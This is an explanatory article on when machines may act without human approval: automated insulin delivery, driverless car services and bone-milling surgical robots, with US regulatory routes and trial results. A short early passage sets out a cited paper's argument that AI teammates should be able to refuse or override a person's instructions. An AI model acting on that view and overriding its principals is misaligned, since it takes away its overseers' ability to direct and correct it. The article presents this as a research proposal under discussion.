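# When machines may act without a human: insulin pumps, driverless cars, surgical robots and AI teammates

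## What it means for a machine to act without a human

An autonomous machine carries out at least some of its actions without a person approving each one. Regulators already permit several kinds to work on patients or among the public. Automated insulin delivery systems, which combine a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump, adjust insulin for people with diabetes. Automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set limits, drive cars through cities with nobody at the wheel. A few surgical robots mill bone or harvest hair follicles while a surgeon watches. For each kind, someone had to decide what the machine may do alone, what evidence is needed to allow it, and who is responsible when it does harm. Computer scientists have begun to ask the same questions about AI teammates, which are AI systems that work with people towards a shared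 goal and take instructions from them.

While a woman with type 1 diabetes sleeps, a sensor under her skin sends glucose readings to a small program. The program calculates how much insulin she needs, and a pump on her body delivers it without waking her.

An empty car on its way to collect a passenger reaches a junction as a cyclist approaches from the left. The car waits, then turns.

A robot mills a cavity in a patient's thigh bone for a hip implant. The surgeon stands by with her hands off the cutter and watches the tool and the monitor.

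Nobody approved the pump's dose, the car's turn or that particular pass of the robot's cutter before it happened. But the surgeon could have stopped the robot at once, while the woman could not have stopped the pump as she slept, and nobody was aboard the car to stop it. We need some terms to describe these differences exactly.

### Authority to act and authority to override

Authority to act is permission for a machine to do something without asking a person first. Authority to override is permission for a machine to refuse, change or act against a person's instruction. A machine can have either one without the other, but people easily confuse them because both make a machine look independent.

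Take a powered wheelchair. Suppose its maker lets it drive itself from the bedroom to the kitchen, and builds it to give up control the moment the user touches the joystick. This chair has authority to act and none to override. Now suppose instead that the chair never moves until the user pushes the joystick, but will not roll forward when its sensors detect a staircase ahead. It starts nothing by itself, and it can still defeat an instruction. (One might object that staying put is also an action. Perhaps, but then the permission covers only the blocking of a command.)

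*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) distinguishes between deciding independently and overriding a human teammate's instructions, and asks when people should let artificial agents do each. It argues that AI teammates should have some capacity for intelligent disobedience, which means refusing or overriding an instruction to serve the instructing person's own goals or safety, and it grades that capacity by level. The paper also names insulin pumps, autonomous vehicles and surgical robots as machines that are gaining autonomy to act without human intervention. Permission to act without intervention does not imply permission to override instructions. For example, a regulator could let an insulin pump dose a sleeping patient without also letting it override her instructions when she is awake.

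### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. A human is in the loop when they must approve each action before it happens. A human is on the loop when they watch the machine and can intervene, but need not approve each action. A human is out of the loop when no one is both watching the machine and able to intervene in time.

The surgeon occupies more than one of these positions in a single operation. She is in the loop while she reviews the cutting plan, because the robot does nothing until she accepts it, and on the loop once the cutter starts. The sleeping woman is nominally on the loop, since her system has alarms and she can intervene, but in practice she is out of it unless an alarm wakes her.

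SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually known as J3016, defines a person's role by what the design expects of that person. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This is a sensible convention for a set of definitions, but it means that a document that puts a human on the loop describes only the design. Anyone granting a machine permission to act needs separate evidence that the human is in fact watching.

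### Four functions in every decision

Each loop term applies a single label to a whole decision, which can hide important differences in who sets goals, who approves risky actions and who remains accountable, as the clinical robotics review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* points out. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, gives a more detailed breakdown. *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC/TR 60601-4-1, 2017) splits what a system does into four functions, which Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, list as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. Generating an option means working out something the machine could do, and monitoring means keeping track of the situation and of how the action is going. A person or a computer can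 perform each function, and sometimes they share one.

IEC gives manufacturers three sample methods (descriptive, binary and weighted) for turning this into a degree of autonomy, and works through six examples, including a robot that reshapes bone and an automated external defibrillator. The descriptive method is enough for the three scenes.

| Function | Insulin system at night | Driverless car | Bone-milling robot |
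|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Program calculates a dose | Driving system works out possible manoeuvres | Planning software proposes a cutting plan |
| Select | Program | Driving system | Surgeon |
| Execute | Pump, on the program's command | Driving system | Robot |
| Monitor | Sensor and program; the patient only if an alarm wakes her | Driving system | Robot and surgeon together |

The main difference between surgical robots and automated insulin systems is whether a person chooses the machine's actions before it carries them out. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the more autonomous robots now on the US market all limit risk by having the surgeon review the options and decide which automated actions the robot should execute. The insulin system has no such step, even while the patient sleeps. The US Food and Drug Administration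 (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines the system's dosing program in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) as a device that calculates drug doses automatically and commands a connected pump to deliver them.

The entries in the table depend on what counts as an option. The surgeon selects the overall cutting plan, while the robot selects each millimetre of the cut. Similarly, a passenger chooses where to go and the driving system chooses when to turn. SAE International excludes destinations and departure times from the driving task for roughly this reason. The statement that "a human makes the decision" is therefore incomplete without an account of how much the machine does after each human decision, and for how long.

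A single grade leaves out this detail, and sources can disagree about which grade to give. Lee and colleagues place the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot made by Think Surgical, at level 3 of a surgical scale, while *Surgery 4.0*, an article on operating-room technology, places robots that work the same way at level 4.

### The six driving levels

The best-known grades are SAE International's for cars, which are based on who controls steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, who performs the fallback when the system cannot carry on, and whether the system has operating limits. Operating limits are the conditions in which a machine may act alone, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. For cars, the technical term is operational design domain.

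- **Level 0, no driving automation:** the driver does all the driving, even if the car gives warnings or brakes in an emergency.
- **Level 1, driver assistance:** the system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2, partial driving automation:** the system handles both steering and speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- **Level 3, conditional driving automation:** the system does all the driving within its operating limits, and a person must be ready to take over on request.
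- **Level 4, high driving automation:** the system does all the driving within its operating limits and performs its own fallback, so no one has to take over.
- **Level 5, full driving automation:** the system does the same wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

The Level 3 user does not fit the loop terms well. SAE International does not expect this person to supervise, so they are hardly on the loop, but it does expect them to respond when the system issues a request, so they are not out of the loop either.

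SAE International presents its levels as descriptive and technical, with no normative or legal force. It treats the numbers as names with no ranking implied, so the list is not a scale of danger or safety. The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, and nobody can determine the level by measuring how the car behaves. A level applies to a feature, and only while that feature is on, so one car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on the highway, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 parking.

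That list contains a counterexample to the ladder reading. The Level 4 feature parks the car unsupervised, presumably at little more than walking pace. The Level 2 feature steers at highway speed, supervised by a person who may not be paying attention. Most people would worry more about a mistake by the Level 2 feature. Risk depends on speed, surroundings, who is nearby and how well the software works, and the level doesn't measure any of these.

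Writers on surgical robots have come to the same view. Nagy and Haidegger score a system's independence, the complexity of its surroundings and the complexity of its task on separate scales, so moving pegs on a training board is scored differently from stopping acute bleeding. Lee and colleagues favour basing regulation on levels of autonomy, but concede that risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

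A level is still useful for assessing risk because it shows how the work is divided between driver and system, and therefore where to look for failures. At Level 2 the obvious place is the driver's attention, at Level 3 the handover from system to driver, and at Level 4 the system's ability to handle problems without the driver's help.

However, the levels are a poor guide to authority to override. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking outside the scheme, reasoning that a momentary intervention does not change who is driving, so a Level 0 car may brake without any command from its driver. A Level 3 system must disengage immediately when the user asks, but a Level 4 or 5 system may delay. The short definitions of the levels do not mention this small authority to override.

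### Two regulatory starting points

US law regulates medical devices and cars in opposite ways. The maker of a new pump controller or surgical robot needs authorisation before selling it. According to FDA, any device not in commercial distribution before 28 May 1976 automatically falls into class III, the high-risk class, regardless of the risk it poses, and stays there until FDA moves it to a lower class. There are three routes to market.

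- **510(k):** the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market that does not itself need premarket approval. The name comes from a section of the statute.
- **De Novo:** the maker has no predicate to point to, and asks FDA to classify a new type of device as low risk (class I) or medium risk (class II).
- **Premarket approval:** the maker of a class III device goes through the most stringent review, which Lee and colleagues note often costs far more time and money than the process for class II.

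The insulin program from the first scene shows how the routes connect. FDA received Tandem Diabetes Care's De Novo request for its Control-IQ technology on 15 July 2019 and placed the technology in class II with special controls on 13 December 2019. Special controls are requirements that the agency attaches to a whole type of device, and here they included clinical data and a test with intended users. Control-IQ could then serve as a predicate, so another company with a substantially equivalent controller can now take the 510(k) route if it meets the same special controls. Because one De Novo decision can set the requirements for every similar machine that follows, it deserves more scrutiny than its place in the middle of the list might suggest.

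A known weakness of comparing each new device with a predicate is that a series of small changes can produce a device far more complex than the first. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found this "predicate creep" in surgical robotics. Of the 49 surgical robots they identified, 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. The 510(k) group included both robots that a surgeon controls throughout and the TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches, so how much a machine does by itself does not alone determine its route.

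Cars have no federal equivalent of any of this. The manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle complies with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which issues the standards, does not approve a model before sale, although it can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The agency wrote the standards around human drivers. They cover such things as brakes, lamps and the position of controls, while the states test and license drivers. An automated driving system is both equipment and driver, so it does not fit neatly into this division. SAE International's J3016 does not fill the gap, because it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. It leaves the manufacturer to decide a feature's level, operating limits and proper use.

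Permission therefore means different things in the two fields. A pump may set doses under a dated federal order with conditions attached. A car's software may drive, at federal level, mainly on the strength of the manufacturer's own certificate and the absence of an objection. Prior authorisation puts the burden of proof on the maker but adds delay and expense. Lee and colleagues fear that the burden of full premarket approval could keep smaller companies out of surgical robotics. Self-certification lets new designs reach the road sooner but leaves the regulator to find any faults.

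### The questions for a decision-maker

Whoever grants or reviews a permission needs much the same information, whatever the legal route. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery and its training, proposes that each automated function have a declaration stating where and under what conditions it works, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands control back, who may override it and which supervisor is responsible for it. The same list applies to pumps and cars with little change. The order matters because nobody can judge the evidence for a permission before knowing its limits, or assign blame before knowing who was supposed to be in charge.

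1. What may the machine do alone, for whom, and within which operating limits?
2. What evidence shows that it is safe enough within those limits?
3. What does it do when it detects a fault or reaches the edge of them?
4. Who prevails when the person and the machine disagree?
5. Who monitors it in use, who can withdraw the permission, and who is liable for harm?
6. If the machine is an AI teammate that may refuse or override instructions, which of the answers for pumps, cars and surgical robots still hold?

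## Letting an insulin pump set its own doses

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and the dose they need changes from hour to hour. A serious error in either direction can kill. Too much insulin pushes blood glucose too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Too little lets glucose climb, and the body burns fat instead of glucose, producing acids called ketones. Within hours this can become diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it said in a statement quoted by MobiHealthNews that a wrong calculation, a delayed dose or a lost connection could lead to either condition.

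An insulin underdose usually develops more slowly than an overdose and leaves more time for rescue. Nobody can remove insulin once it is under the skin, and Control-IQ treats a dose as active for five hours. Users cannot change that setting, according to PANTHER, a diabetes technology programme. Treating low blood sugar takes sugar, which a pump cannot supply, so someone has to wake up and eat. But pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin, so a patient whose pump stops has no slower-acting reserve. Stopping the pump is therefore a fairly safe response for an hour or two but a dangerous one overnight.

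### The dosing cycle

An insulin pump delivers a continuous trickle of background (basal) insulin to cover the body's needs between meals. It also delivers larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or to correct high glucose. Control-IQ automatically adjusts the basal insulin and gives some of the boluses.

Every five minutes the sensor sends a glucose reading from the fluid under the skin, which can differ from the glucose level in the blood. The program then predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. According to the FDA decision memorandum reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN190034*, it uses earlier readings, the insulin already delivered and whatever the user has entered about food, exercise and sleep. It compares the prediction with fixed thresholds, which Tandem Diabetes Care publishes in its user guide, to work out how to adjust insulin delivery.

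| What the pump does | Normal setting | Sleep setting | Exercise setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops background insulin | Prediction of 70 mg/dL or less | 70 or less | 80 or less |
| Reduces background insulin | 112.5 or less | 112.5 or less | 140 or less |
| Increases background insulin | 160 or more | 120 or more | 160 or more |
| Gives a correction bolus | 180 or more | Never | 180 or more |

Between the thresholds for reducing and increasing, the pump keeps to the background rate in the patient's own settings.

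The program applies safety limits to each dose before the pump delivers it. The maximum background rate depends on the patient's insulin sensitivity, her usual daily insulin total and the amount still active in her body. A correction bolus cannot exceed six units, and the program will not give one within an hour of any other bolus. The cycle starts again with the next reading.

### One dose, worked through

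Suppose the woman who slept through her doses is now awake and took a bolus for lunch two hours ago. Her glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL (her correction factor), and 1.2 units of the lunch dose are still active. Control-IQ is already increasing her background insulin, which is a condition for an automatic correction.

1. Predicted glucose in 30 minutes: 190 + (2 × 30) = 250 mg/dL.
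2. Distance above the correction target of 110: 250 − 110 = 140 mg/dL.
3. Insulin needed to cover that distance: 140 ÷ 50 = 2.8 units.
4. Less the insulin still active: 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 units.
5. Share that the system delivers: 60% of 1.6 = 0.96 units.

The 60% share and the six-unit cap appear in AGDT's *Tandem t slimX2 with Control IQ* (2022), a fact sheet from a working group of the German Diabetes Society. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) gives the same share and target for Control-IQ+, the newer version. The arithmetic above is a simplification, because the real prediction may not follow a straight line and AGDT lists total daily insulin as a further input without giving the formula that combines the inputs.

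Holding back 40% of the correction leaves a margin for sensor error. Ignoring the extra background insulin, the active insulin will lower her glucose by 60 mg/dL and the reduced dose will lower it by another 48, so she ends at about 142, inside the target range. The full 1.6 units would take her to 110. If the sensor was reading 40 mg/dL too high, the reduced dose would leave her at about 102, while the full dose would leave her at 70, on the edge of a low. If she needs more insulin, the program can give another correction an hour later. Tandem says that reducing the dose and waiting between corrections prevents "insulin stacking", in which doses pile up before earlier ones have finished working.

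In this example, three quarters of the 0.96-unit dose comes from the predicted rise in glucose. With a prediction of 190 instead of 250, the same steps would give 0.24 units. The pump's manual bolus calculator uses only the current sensor reading and would recommend 0.4 units at the same target.

She may not notice any of this, because the pump doesn't beep or vibrate when an automatic correction starts. The phone app displays the correction and she can cancel it partway through, but she is on the loop only if she happens to look at her phone. If the same rise happened at night with the sleep setting on, the pump would increase her background insulin but give no correction bolus, so it has less authority to act when she is least able to notice a mistake.

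### From stopping insulin to dosing for meals

FDA first allowed pumps only to stop insulin on their own. In 2013 it approved Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, which suspended insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set level and the user did not respond. Stopping insulin was easier to allow than giving it, because an unneeded dose may cause low glucose that the patient sleeps through, while an unneeded two-hour pause raises glucose for a while.

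Later versions acted on a forecast. Tandem's Basal-IQ, the subject of FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, suspended insulin when it predicted low blood glucose. A regulator can still permit stopping separately. FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate code for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin, and in February FDA (2026) cleared a Medtronic predictive controller under that code and others.

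Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which FDA approved in 2016, was the first commercial hybrid closed loop, a system that adjusts insulin by itself but relies on the user to announce meals. It could raise the background rate as well as lower it, but users still gave every bolus themselves. Tandem's Control-IQ added automatic correction boluses in December 2019. In a release carried by MPO (2020), Tandem called it the first system cleared to give them. A July 2026 comparison by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators, lists a later system that gives no automatic boluses and instead raises background insulin to as much as four times its usual rate.

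Meal doses were harder to automate. A Control-IQ user counts the grams of carbohydrate in her meal, and the pump calculates a dose for her to approve. Beta Bionics' iLet, cleared in 2023, removed the need for counting and approval. The user tells it roughly how large the meal is, and the software, in FDA's description, "independently determines and commands meal doses".

Diabeloop says its DBLG2 went further in December 2025 because users need not announce meals. But the summary accompanying the device's clearance (FDA, 2025), which Diabeloop also wrote, describes a hybrid closed loop in which the patient reviews and confirms each recommended meal bolus. If the patient doesn't announce a meal, the system can respond to the food only with its background adjustments and corrections.

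In January 2022 no fully closed loop was on sale anywhere, according to NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Artificial pancreas proves ‘life-changing’ for very young children with type 1 diabetes* (2022). Four years later the British company CamDiab obtained European approval for one, with an algorithm that needs neither carbohydrate counts nor mealtime doses (CamDiab, *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, 2026). In March 2026 CamDiab and its partner mylife Diabetes Care introduced it as CamAPS Liberty, a mode that users of an existing app can switch on (CamDiab and mylife Diabetes Care, 2026). The Diabetes Times' *CamAPS Liberty* reports that the mode has not been studied in pregnancy or in children under 13 and is not recommended for either group.

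### What FDA requires, and why

FDA's special controls for this type of device are in section 862.1356 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FDA published them with a table that pairs each risk with the measures meant to reduce it. The regulation sets few numerical standards, and much of it requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the files on individual devices show better than the text how strict the requirements are.

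**Clinical data** address the most direct hazard, harm from the wrong dose. The data must come from the people who will use the device, in realistic conditions. They must also cover each type of insulin, unless the maker can justify leaving one out, because a program tuned to one insulin may give the wrong dose of another that acts faster. FDA can require more data after the device goes on sale to look for rare events.

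A human factors study addresses the risk that users will operate the device incorrectly. For Control-IQ, 60 representative users performed critical tasks in a simulation after receiving the same training as customers. The FDA accepted the results as showing that intended users could operate it safely. The study is weaker evidence of how safely a tired user would operate it a year after training.

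**Approved partner devices** reduce the risk that a poor sensor or pump will undermine a sound program. The controller may use only sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared in specified categories, unless the agency agrees to an alternative. The controller's maker must also specify how well the connected devices have to perform and show how they will securely identify one another.

**Safeguards for lost communication** are meant to keep treatment from failing when the sensor, program and pump lose contact. The maker must test what happens during and after an interruption, including what happens to any command under way. Control-IQ, for instance, returns to the programmed background rate, up to a limit.

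**An event log** lets investigators find the cause of a malfunction. It must record the controller's commands, the pump's confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections. Control-IQ also records key presses, settings and every calculation the algorithm makes, each with a timestamp. Without the calculations, an investigator could see that the pump gave 0.96 units but not why. A separate control requires the manufacturers to agree in advance who will report and investigate problems, since a patient may be wearing three companies' products.

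Training also addresses user error and helps prescribers choose suitable patients. Tandem planned live sessions for people new to pumps and a follow-up three to five days later.

**Labelling** sets out for patients and clinicians the limits on letting the pump set its own doses. It must name the compatible insulins and devices, report the rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis in the trial, and rule out use in children except where evidence supports it. The FDA authorised the original Control-IQ for people aged 14 and over. Its label warned against use by anyone who was under six, weighed less than 55 pounds or needed less than 10 units of insulin a day.

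The regulation also requires thorough software testing, but Control-IQ's main trial shows why that cannot replace clinical data. The investigators had to suspend the trial twice, each time because of a software fault. One fault stopped background insulin and gave correction boluses when it should not have, and some participants received too much insulin, though none had a severe low. The other wrongly suspended insulin in about 45 participants, one of whom developed ketosis (a build-up of ketones short of ketoacidosis). Tandem fixed both faults with software patches during the trial.

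A pump's operating limits can widen considerably after the first decision. By May 2025, when FDA (2025) cleared an update, Control-IQ+ covered type 1 diabetes from the age of two and type 2 diabetes in adults. The minimum weight had fallen to 20 pounds and the minimum daily insulin to five units. The update added a faster-acting insulin, Lyumjev, based on a study of 179 people with type 1 diabetes aged 6 to 75, but the clearance also lists Lyumjev for two-year-olds and for adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA may have had good reasons to extend the finding to these groups, but a reviewer who relied on the headline result would miss the extension.

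### What the trials found

Control-IQ's main trial randomly assigned 112 people to the system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automation, for six months at home. The Control-IQ group's glucose was in the target range 71% of the time, against 59% for the comparison group, a difference of nearly three hours a day. Much of the benefit came at night, when glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 22.5% of the time with Control-IQ and 39.1% without it. Control-IQ lowered average glucose and also reduced time below 70 mg/dL, which was 1.6% against 2.3% for the comparison group.

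Neither group had a severe low, which usually means one that requires another person's help. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed. There were 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketosis with Control-IQ and two without it. FDA thought that differences in reporting might explain the gap, since home ketone meters recorded elevated levels about equally often, 14 times in one group and 15 in the other. But the trial was too small to compare rates of severe events, and its participants were relatively well educated, so FDA ordered a one-year follow-up study of at least 1,354 users.

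The agency added in its memorandum that time in range had not been validated as a substitute for clinical outcomes. This concern applies to most of the field, because nearly every trial relies on that measure.

Trials of the other systems vary in design. Bergenstal and colleagues (2013), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, randomly assigned 247 people to pumps with or without automatic suspension, and found about a third fewer night-time lows with automatic suspension. The MiniMed 670G, the first pump to dose by itself, had the weakest trial design. Bergenstal and colleagues (2016), in *JAMA*, followed 124 users with no comparison group. The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022), also in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the iLet with participants' usual care, which for some already included another automated system.

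| System | Design | Time in range | Severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension (2013) | 247 people, randomised, 3 months | Not the main measure | 0, against 4 without suspension |
| MiniMed 670G (2016) | 124 people, no comparison group, 3 months | 67% before, 72% after | 0 |
| Control-IQ (2019) | 168 people, randomised, 6 months | 71%, against 59% | 0 in both groups |
| iLet (2022) | 326 people, randomised, 13 weeks | 11 points higher than usual care | 17.7 per 100 person-years, against 10.8 |

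The iLet's higher rate of severe lows could have been due to chance. It still deserves attention, because the iLet is the system that decides the meal dose instead of the user, and 13 weeks is a short time for counting rare events. The time-in-range figures don't provide a fair ranking of the systems, because the participants started from different levels.

Boughton, in *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, analysed everyday use of CamDiab's hybrid system by 35,714 people in 2024 and found that they spent a median of 69.6% of the time in range. That is close to the trial results for Control-IQ. But the analysis had no comparison group and left out people with fewer than 60 days of sensor data, who may well include those who stopped using the system.

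### What is lost when nobody announces a meal

Food can raise glucose faster than insulin under the skin can lower it. If the user announces a meal, the pump can deliver insulin before glucose rises, whereas a system that waits for the sensor reading to rise always doses late. It cannot simply compensate with a larger dose, because the extra insulin would still be working after the food had been absorbed.

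Diabeloop reports that on days when users announced no meals, their average time in range was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than with every meal announced, or roughly 45 to 85 minutes less a day. Overall rates of low blood sugar did not change, though individual results varied considerably. European users announced no meals on about 9% of days, in a pool of 800,000 patient-days. All of these figures come only from the manufacturer's release, published by Barchart as *DBLG2 from Diabeloop becomes the first automated insulin delivery*. The release attributes the time-in-range estimate to several studies, some of them randomised, but clinicians cannot tell from a range of averages which patients will do badly.

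CamDiab's announcement of its fully closed loop contains no glucose results, and the one study it cites is about what living with such a system was like. Some evidence on an earlier version looks independent, although CamDiab's founder was among the researchers. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2023), in *Diabetes Care*, had 26 adults with poor glucose control use a fully closed loop for eight weeks and an ordinary pump with a sensor for another eight. Time in range averaged 50% with the closed loop and 36% with the ordinary pump.

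That is a large gain for people who struggle with mealtime doses, but it still leaves them well short of the roughly 70% that hybrid users typically reach. Whether a fully closed loop is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Permission based on the average user covers both someone who often forgets to dose for lunch, who could gain a good deal, and a careful carbohydrate counter, who would probably give up some glucose control in return for less work.

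### The systems patients built for themselves

Some patients were running automatic background insulin at home before the FDA approved the first commercial system in 2016. In the United States, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand had a working closed loop by the end of 2013, and in 2015 they published a design, OpenAPS, that others could copy. Other volunteers wrote Loop for the iPhone and AndroidAPS for Android phones. Many early users depended on old Medtronic pumps with a security flaw that let outside software send them commands.

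Nobody had authorised these systems, and users had to assemble their own and accept the risk. FDA did not ban people from building them, but in May 2019 it warned patients and clinicians against unauthorised diabetes devices, after a patient who combined an unauthorised sensor program with automated dosing had an insulin overdose that needed medical treatment. This single case illustrates the hazard that the rule on partner devices later addressed. A dosing program can work as designed and still overdose someone if the glucose figure it receives is wrong.

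The evidence in favour came later. Lum and colleagues (2021), in *Diabetes Technology & Therapeutics*, followed 558 people who had chosen to start using Loop. Time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Reported severe lows also fell steeply, but the earlier figure relied on participants' memories. People who choose to build a medical device are also not typical patients.

Burnside and colleagues (2022), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, addressed that second problem by randomly assigning 97 children and adults in New Zealand to either a version of AndroidAPS running the OpenAPS algorithm or a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in range was 71% with automation and 55% without it. No one in either group had a severe low or ketoacidosis, although two people left the automated group because of connection problems. The result compares well with Control-IQ's.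 The trial supports the algorithm more than the practice of building one's own system, since the researchers supplied the equipment and the participants had support.

FDA's more lasting response was to provide a legal route through its rules for interoperable devices. These let a company submit a dosing program separately from the sensor and pump, which suited software that patients had written to link other firms' hardware. Tidepool, a non-profit, turned Loop into a product with the controls that the regulation requires, and FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023. Diabeloop then chose Tidepool Loop as the predicate for DBLG2, a commercial system that it promotes as needing no meal announcements. FDA therefore judged DBLG2 by comparing it with a product derived from software that patients had built without permission.

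## Letting a car drive with no one at the wheel

The FDA had to authorize each automated insulin system before its maker could sell it. Most of the driverless cars now carrying passengers in the United States did not need a federal review of how well their software drove before going on the road.

### Who runs driverless services

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs by far the largest service in the country. It had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities in November 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). Earlier that year, it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

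Most of these cars operate in three areas. Waymo gives few details of its fleet, but Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* Newer markets such as Denver had only dozens. The company reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, attributes these targets to a Semafor report with unnamed sources.

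Passengers encounter the operating limits of a driverless service mainly as limits on where it will take them. In November Waymo added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to its 210-square-mile Los Angeles area. Riders still could not travel to or from the city's main airport (*Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Other American operators are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox had 105 vehicles in July, carrying passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Aurora runs driverless lorries on ten routes across the southern states and planned to have about 200 by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq (2026). Uber, which relies on partners' vehicles, hopes to have 2,000 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2027. In China, Baidu said its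 Apollo Go service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

### What the remote staff decide

These companies also employ people who help the cars remotely. For example, a Waymo car might reach a street half blocked by cones and be unable to identify the open lane. It can then send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and picks an answer or suggests a path. Waymo says the assistant does not steer or brake. The driving system treats the answer as advice and still controls every movement, so it can reject a path it classifies as unsafe.

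The car alone makes any decision needed within a second or two, such as braking for a pedestrian or judging a gap in traffic. Video takes time to reach a remote assistant, and an assistant who has just opened the feed needs more time to understand the scene. The assistant is in the loop only when the car waits for an answer, which may happen just once in a journey.

This arrangement lets a small staff support a large fleet, since most cars need no help at any moment. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. In a letter dated 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told developers that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. An assistant who waits for questions cannot prevent such mistakes if the car does not detect the problem.

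California's rules use "remote operator" for someone who monitors a driverless car and can talk to its passengers, whether or not that person can also drive it. Because the title covers such different roles, anyone judging whether a driverless car should be permitted needs to know which commands the remote staff can send, whether the car can reject them, how many cars each person covers and what happens when the connection fails.

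### Federal rules for the vehicle, state rules for its operation

NHTSA's equipment standards apply to a driverless car as they do to any other. The states decide who or what may drive it, and they also handle insurance, traffic law and passenger services.

Waymo's current cars still have steering wheels and pedals. They can meet the federal equipment standards, so the company did not need special federal permission to remove the human driver. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains that Zoox's vehicle, unlike Waymo's fleet, needed federal approval because it has no steering wheel or pedals. For a pedestrian crossing in front of either car, the software matters much more than the controls.

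States regulate driverless cars in very different ways. Texas required no state permit for driverless operation until a 2025 law made commercial operators seek authorisation from its motor vehicle department. California has several levels of permit. Cities often have little say. After Waymo arrived in San Diego in the summer of 2026, some officials there asked the state for more control over when and where robotaxis may run.

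### Why there is no federal driving test

The absence is partly historical, since the states have always been responsible for driving tests. Much of the rest is due to the law on federal standards. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a standard must meet a safety need, be practicable and be "stated in objective terms". Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the test procedures must also let them make sure that a vehicle complies.

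A parking brake suits this kind of rule. It must hold the car still for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing either way, and anyone with a slope and a watch can check the result. An equivalent rule for passing a cyclist is harder to write, because the right distance and speed depend on the road, the oncoming traffic and whether the cyclist is about to swerve. NHTSA could publish a fixed set of test scenes, but a developer can tune its software to them. If the agency instead varies the scenes without warning, the manufacturer cannot be sure before sale that its certificate is correct.

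NHTSA has been moving slowly towards a test of driving competence. Its spring 2025 agenda still had such tests at the stage before any proposed rule, according to the law firm Sidley. On 10 March 2026 the agency announced the start of a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving systems. On 30 July, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium run with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the first standards.

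NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that he expected the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. The consortium's three-year project, announced in July 2026, would not finish until around the middle of 2029. The agency could write a standard from the consortium's early results, but it would be setting the test before the work meant to inform it was complete.

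### What a Part 555 exemption permits

Federal law generally forbids a company to sell a vehicle, or put it into interstate commerce, unless it meets every applicable safety standard. Part 555 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the procedure for temporary exceptions. NHTSA can grant one if it serves the public interest and the aims of federal vehicle safety law, and if the applicant meets at least one of four statutory conditions:

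- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. Only companies that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year can use this ground.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without lowering safety unreasonably.
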